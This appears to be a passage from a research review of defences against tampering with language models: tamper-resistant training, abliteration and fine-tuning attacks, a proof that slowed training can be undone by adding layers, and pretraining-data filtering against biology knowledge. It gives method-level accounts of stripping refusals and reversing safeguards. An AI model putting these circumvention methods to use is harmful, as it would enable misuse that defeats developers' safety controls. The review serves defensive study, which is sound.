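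These results agree with the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, in which longer fine-tuning weakened six defences, but they don't rule out a better method. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied attacks, for longer or during pretraining, might work better.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while leading open-weight models are far larger. Hossain and colleagues ran brief tests on two bigger models without added defences. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's to 0.93, slightly above their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Larger models therefore seem no harder to tamper with, but the tests don't show whether a defence would work better on them. Cost may be one reason why defences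 have rarely been tried on larger models. If each of TAR's 750 rounds runs one full simulated attack of 64 steps, the developer has to run 48,000 attack steps on its own model.

### What a fine-tuning service could gain

Several of these defences come from work that assumed weaker attackers than TamperBench does. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a restricted attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against the strongest attack of this kind. Then they searched for new attack settings against each defended model, so that a defence couldn't succeed just because it had been tuned against the same attack.

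With tuned settings, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after the restricted attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning the settings usually reduced the loss of ability too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster's MMLU-Pro loss fell from 14 points to 8. Against full-strength low-rank fine-tuning, neither method brought the score below 0.82 on any of the three models, with or without tuned settings.

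A fine-tuning service can come close to enforcing the restrictions by capping the number of training steps and screening the data, while anyone who has downloaded a model can ignore them. If a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, and the provider's filter removes 90% of the harmful ones, 20 harmful examples remain among 820. That is about 2.4%, close to the share in the restricted attack, so an imperfect filter can be enough if the model can withstand training on the harmful examples that remain.

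The provider can also fix the learning rate. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, TAR resisted the attack for 510 steps at the lowest rate, while an undefended model failed after 93. Offering only that rate would slow fine-tuning for honest customers too, but it would keep attackers in the range where the defence works.

The case for using tamper-resistant training this way rests mainly on one good result, from one defence on one small model. The 2% limit also doesn't protect against data that looks harmless, and a cap of 64 steps would be tight for many honest customers. Still, tamper-resistant training suits a hosted service better than the open-weight release many of its developers intended it for, because the host can limit the size of the attack.

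### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend against attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested them against attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tried two attacks: abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's activations on which its refusals mostly depend, and supplying the opening words of a compliant reply.

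On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. On another set, AdvBench, it raised the rate from 0% to 96% for SEAM and from 4% to 62% for TAR. Supplying the opening words raised the rate on BeaverTails to only 6% for SEAM and 9% for TAR.

SEAM failed against abliteration because its defence makes training on harmful text damage the model, and abliteration involves no such training. Abliteration lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

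The headline figures come from a generous way of counting. An edit can target any of the model's 32 layers, and the team tried three strengths at each, which makes 96 edited versions. They counted a request as a success if at least one of the 96 answered it. Nobody would run a model that way for long, so the results for smaller numbers of edits are more informative. Here they are for BeaverTails:

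| Safeguard | No attack | One edit, picked at random | One edit, picked with a trial set | Ten edits, picked with a trial set | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

A single well-chosen edit accounts for most of the attack's effect on SEAM, so an attacker could make one altered model and share it. The best single edit has almost no effect on TAR, where the rise to 26% comes from having many attempts. Repetition alone might explain some of that rise, so a fair comparison would give the unedited model the same number of attempts.

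TAR may be weaker than this table suggests, however. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and test set, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, the success rate against TAR is 33% in the paper's main results and 77% in its comparison of numbers of edits. The tests may also understate TAR's resistance, because Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps when training it, while the original team used 64. We can say with some confidence that TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM did, and that it again greatly reduced the model's general performance. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the standard one.

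Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It follows the same plan as TAR, with abliteration as the rehearsed attack. In each round, the program tries removing the refusal direction at every layer and picks the layer where this most helps the model produce harmful text. If w̃ stands for the weights after that edit, the training minimises

−γ₁ × log(L_harmful(w̃)) + γ₂ × L_refusal(w)

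so the edited model gets worse at harmful answers while the unedited one continues to refuse. (The published version adds a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep it from misbehaving near zero.)

On a small Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART cut the success of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, when it had refused none before. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team compared several combinations:

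| Safeguard | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning, which it doesn't simulate during training, and TAR did comparatively little against abliteration. Combining them helped against both attacks, but the model still answered two thirds of the harmful requests after abliteration. A developer could keep adding simulations of known attacks to the training, but only until the model is released. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including merging it with another model, deleting some of its weights and storing them less precisely. They report that nobody has yet tested these adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

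*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found the same problem as Kuo's team. It tested three open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, including a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and another model with safety built into its pretraining. The researchers combined malicious system prompts with supplied openings for the models' replies, and separately removed refusals from the activations. Both kinds of attack substantially increased harmful replies. The study recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before release, which seems like the minimum, since an attacker will start with whichever is easiest to attack.

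### A proof about slowing training down

Many defences have been broken, but that doesn't prove that a good one is impossible. Rosati and colleagues do prove a limit on defences that work by making fine-tuning slow.

Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. Where the surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. If L is the sharpest curvature in any direction, the longest safe learning rate is about 1/L. Now suppose that the harmful skill lies in a gentler direction with a curvature of 1. Each step covers only 1/L of the remaining distance in that direction, so the share left after k steps is

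(1 − 1/L)^k ≈ e^(−k/L)

The attacker needs about 2,300 steps to cover 90% of the distance if L is 1,000, and about 2.3 million if L is a million. In the second case, each step may be so small that it is lost to rounding. A defender who can raise L without changing the model's replies can therefore make training as slow as they like.

The team built SpecDef, a defence that does this. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies their largest stretches by a large factor, and adds a layer after each to shrink the result back. The model answers as before, and its MMLU score changed by at most 0.6 points in the team's tests. But when they multiplied the stretches by 10,000 and tried to retrain the model on hazardous biology, its ability to predict text collapsed at every learning rate they tried. SpecDef also worked on a 20-billion-parameter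 version of gpt-oss, in one of the few tests of tamper resistance on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

SpecDef has an obvious drawback, which is that it blocks harmless fine-tuning too, and with it one of the main reasons for wanting open weights. It also has a fatal one. Let M be the largest stretch in a network of n layers. The team prove that an attacker who adds at most (k − 1) × n layers can reduce it to

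M^(1/k)

A stretch of a million, for example, is the same as three stretches of 100 in a row, so spreading it over three layers makes each one manageable. If the attacker can tolerate a stretch of m in each layer, they need

k = log M / log m

With m at 100, a defender who raises M from a million to a trillion only increases k from 3 to 6. The attacker's model therefore only doubles in size, although the defence is nominally a million times stronger.

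The team checked this on a model with 360 million parameters, applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing a factor of 10 million required one ten times as large. The tenfold increase raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which is an inconvenience. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the same increase would be a serious expense for anyone but a government.

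A companion theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. If the inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't amplify signals much, as is usual, a defender can raise curvature without limit only in the weight matrices. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature must therefore change those matrices, and the attacker can counter it in the same way. Rosati and colleagues rejected two other ways to slow training. One is to trap the attacker at a bad solution, but such traps are rare, hard to find and easy to escape. The other is to move the model far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model starts close to solutions for most of the tasks people fine-tune it for.

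The researchers conclude that slowing training down can provide safety (protection against accidents and unskilled attackers) but not security against a well-funded opponent who understands the defence. A customer of a fine-tuning service is in a weaker position than the attacker in the proof, because the customer can't add layers to the provider's model.

The proof doesn't cover every defence, because it assumes that the attacker has suitable training data and only needs the training to go faster. If a model never learned the dangerous material, faster training doesn't help until the attacker has found and checked that material.

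## Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data

A developer can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing documents about it from the pretraining data. An attacker can still remove the model's refusals, but its answers about that subject will contain little useful information.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 separate facts, and an attacker fine-tunes two models on 100 of them. The first model learned all 1,000 facts in pretraining and was then trained to refuse questions about them. After the attack, it may well answer questions about all of them. The second model's pretraining data excluded the subject, so it will learn the 100 facts and whatever follows from them but will still lack most of the other 900.

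Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject, but it tends to leave much of that knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can recover it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw signs of this when they fine-tuned small models on medical text. The loss on that text fell steeply almost at once in models that had unlearned medicine, but gradually in models pretrained on little or no medical text.

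Developers can also use safety pretraining, which shapes a model's behaviour during pretraining, for example by adding examples of refusals or labelling toxic passages as toxic. Behaviour learned this way may be harder to remove than behaviour learned later, but the model still learns the dangerous subject, so an attacker only has to change how it behaves.

### Filtering 410 million documents

The fullest public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions.

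The filter starts with a list of 6,178 terms, which another language model extracted from research papers on subjects related to biological weapons. It flags any document that contains at least two of them. The "strong filter" removes every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak filter" does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it runs the flagged documents through a classifier and keeps those classified as harmless, so it removes only 4.96%. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

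A list of terms flags a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects. The list includes both "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter would remove a newspaper article that mentioned the two together.

If the web pages in the pretraining data included a million documents on the target subjects, a filter that catches 98% of them would miss about 20,000. Those documents may matter more for larger models, which can learn more from each one, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

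### Scores before and after attack

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge, so researchers can publish results without revealing anything hazardous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. It also prepared a harder version in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

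| Model, before any attack | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Without the answer options, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. The weak filter barely reduced general knowledge. But the unfiltered model was not at expert level either, because the team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original questions. The filter therefore had only 8 to 12 points' worth of knowledge to remove, and there would be much more to remove from a leading model.

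For comparison, the team applied circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. Before any tampering, the two defences worked about equally well. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were removed.

The team fine-tuned each model twice through a set of 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. It repeated the attack four times, twice with low-rank fine-tuning. The team reports that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences added after pretraining.

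The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio didn't change. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, which is an advantage of filtering over refusals.

Filtering did worse against an attack on the activations, which raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The attack did not work when the answer options were hidden, so the team suspects that it improved the models' guessing. Combining filtering with circuit breakers protected models against this attack better than either defence alone. The team also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

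### What 10,000 steps amount to

Ten thousand steps sounds like a great deal of training. As a share of what the model had already read, it is tiny:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The attack also cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run took about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly $50 at current rental prices. They also describe the result less favorably, as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. Training for ten times as long would cost an attacker about $500, whereas the contract for all the study's pretraining runs was $476,000.

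The attacker's full cost has two parts:

cost = cost of the data + cost of the computing

The $50 covers only the computing. The WMDP datasets and questions, which cover hacking and chemistry as well as biology, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* therefore suggests that good training data could be the real obstacle, requiring perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for truly dangerous material, and only one attacker has to pay for the data.

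The attack had an advantage over a real one because the 24,453 papers included those that experts had used to write the test questions. A criminal is unlikely to find training material that matches a project so closely. But the attack may also have been weaker than a real one in some ways, because the team tuned its attacks but reports only one learning rate, and the choice of rate made a large difference in tests by Rosati and colleagues. The result is good evidence that filtering works better than defences added after pretraining, but it is little evidence of how well filtering would work against an attacker with billions of tokens of suitable text.

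### The 2026 tests

Later studies have mostly used smaller models and harmless subjects. Rathi and Radford tried to limit medical ability in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving their ability in biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, which leaves the rest of the document usable. Removing only the words and phrases reduced medical ability by the same amount and harmed biology less.

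Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. After word-level removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation; after document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. Compared with unlearning, filtering increased an attacker's work by much smaller factors. Restoring the largest models to the unfiltered level took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text after document removal and 13 times as much after word-level removal.

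*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text an attacker then needed to restore a model with about 1 billion parameters.

| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
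|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in this model, with little loss on other subjects. But every defence failed, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

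These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mostly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to restore a model's predictions of medical text, while the earlier team asked factual questions. A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as 16 of the papers used in Glarou and Jaggi's attack. A model could learn the style and vocabulary of medical writing from 16 papers, which would improve its predictions, but it would learn few medical facts. When Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions, the suppressed model still scored below the merely filtered one at the end of an attack that ran well past 2.09 million tokens.

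The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore ranges from slight to more than tenfold, depending on the models and the measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites only the tenfold figure.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences instead of text, and left out all proteins from viruses. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. Training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability at every size, and for the largest model this cost less than $80. Anyone can download most of the relevant sequences from public databases, so the need to obtain data offers little protection in this field.

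Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took 30 to 80 times as much computing as restoring the 150-million-parameter one, though training the larger model had also taken about 20 times as much. The trend still favours the defender, because larger models gain more from the dangerous data, so filtering it out leaves the attacker with a larger gap to close. However, the largest models in all these studies are far smaller than leading ones, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at that scale.

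### Bringing the knowledge back through the prompt

Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but an attacker can supply it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions, each written from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could read and reason normally and had lacked only the facts.

Circuit breakers stopped the models from using the abstracts, even on questions whose answers the abstracts contained. But when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, which anyone with downloaded weights can do, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

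It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. As the team points out, someone who has already found a paper containing the answer could just read it. The model would add more if it could find the right papers itself, or combine dozens of them into a working plan. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that never learned the field may struggle as novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. It would be one of the more useful experiments, because current models can search the web and read very long documents.

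### Knowledge, habits and general skills

*Deep Ignorance* also attacked two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, from an earlier project on safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues. That project had filtered out toxic and harmful text in general, rather than text from a particular branch of science. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to break with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

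The team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model can learn the details of a laboratory method only from the few documents that describe it, but it can learn to be rude, or to do as it is told, from almost any text. A model that has never seen toxic text may also be worse at recognising it. This is still a hypothesis, and the two models are small, but it fits the evidence collected by Casper and colleagues, who report that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but has failed for simple tendencies and for some very narrow scientific topics.

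General skills are even harder to filter out. A model can learn persuasion from novels, advertisements and court judgments, so there is no separate body of text for a developer to remove. Code that defends a computer has much in common with code that attacks one, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A developer could keep a model from learning to hack by removing most programming from its data, but few people would want a model that programs poorly.

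Biology has a milder version of the same problem, because vaccine research and weapons research draw on many of the same papers. When Rathi and Radford removed one subject from the training data, their models got slightly worse at biology, the closest subject, but not at more distant ones. Standard tests could easily miss the loss of knowledge that only a virologist would need. Better classifiers should remove fewer harmless documents by mistake, but they can't help with a document that is both useful and dangerous.

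Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose pretraining data had medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. This suggests that developers can combine word-level filtering with refusal training. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

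### What developers say they filter

Developers disclose little about their filters. Rathi and Radford cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none of the developers that had mentioned filtering by mid-2025 said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

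OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's pretraining data for dangerous material, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's own worst-case study as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. They suggest that whether filtering works may depend on how the developer does it. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, which models DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of the protein model ESM3 left out a large set of viral proteins. Another team has since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes.

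### Knowledge in a removable part

Some researchers let the model read the dangerous material but try to store what it learns in a part they can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that controls which weights each piece of training data can change. In a later version, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the developer divides the weights into a main part and a removable part:

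w = (w_main, w_removable)

Training on dangerous text can change only w_removable. During training on ordinary text, the program sets w_removable to zero, so the main part of the model has to learn to work without it. When training ends, the developer permanently sets w_removable to zero.

This approach should tolerate labelling mistakes better than a filter. Cloud and colleagues found that abilities still ended up in the intended part of the model when only some of the relevant data was labelled. The approach also produces two models from one training run, one with the dangerous knowledge and one without.

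*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several small modules, each for a different subject, which the operator can switch on or off separately. Letting a module's data also change the main part of the model improves the model's performance on that subject, but the model then keeps more of the knowledge when the module is off.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them to process each token. The method trains new experts on the hazardous material and keeps them switched off for ordinary text, so that the old experts' hazardous knowledge falls out of use and decays. But the old experts have already learned the material, so, as with unlearning, the knowledge may still be there but hard to reach.

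A developer that publishes a model's weights has to delete the removable part first, or attackers will switch it on. If the separation worked, attackers then have to teach the model the subject from scratch, as they would with a model trained on filtered data.

### What filtering adds for a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model already has refusals, filters and account reviews. Filtering the pretraining data reduces what an attacker gains when all of these fail. Suppose that an unfiltered model would answer 80% of dangerous questions correctly and a filtered one 40%, and that a jailbreak raises the share of requests each complies with from 10% to 90%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives

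unfiltered: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 before the jailbreak, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 after it

filtered: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 before the jailbreak, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 after it

Filtering halves the harm in both cases, but the absolute reduction is nine times larger after the jailbreak. Filtering would also still work on a stolen copy of the weights, where the model's refusals would be the provider's only other remaining defence.

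A host is also better placed to deal with the main weakness of data filtering. If a customer pastes dangerous papers into a prompt, the host's input filter can screen them, and if the model searches the web, the host can control what it retrieves. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could even use this weakness deliberately, by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted customers.

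Filtering may help fine-tuning services most. A few harmless-looking examples can remove a model's refusals, but teaching it a subject that was filtered out takes a large body of text about that subject, which is much harder to hide from a provider that screens its customers' data. A vaccine company might upload many of the same papers, so the provider would have to find out who the customer is before deciding whether to allow the training. The provider could also cap the amount of training, and the cap could be fairly high for a filtered model, since *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models resisted relearning the material over thousands of steps.

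A developer that hosts its model has less need to filter the pretraining data than one that publishes its weights, and may lose more by doing so. A host can already offer dangerous knowledge to vetted researchers and withhold it from everyone else, but only if the model has learned it. Removable modules would suit a host better than filtering, because it could switch on a virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for the public.
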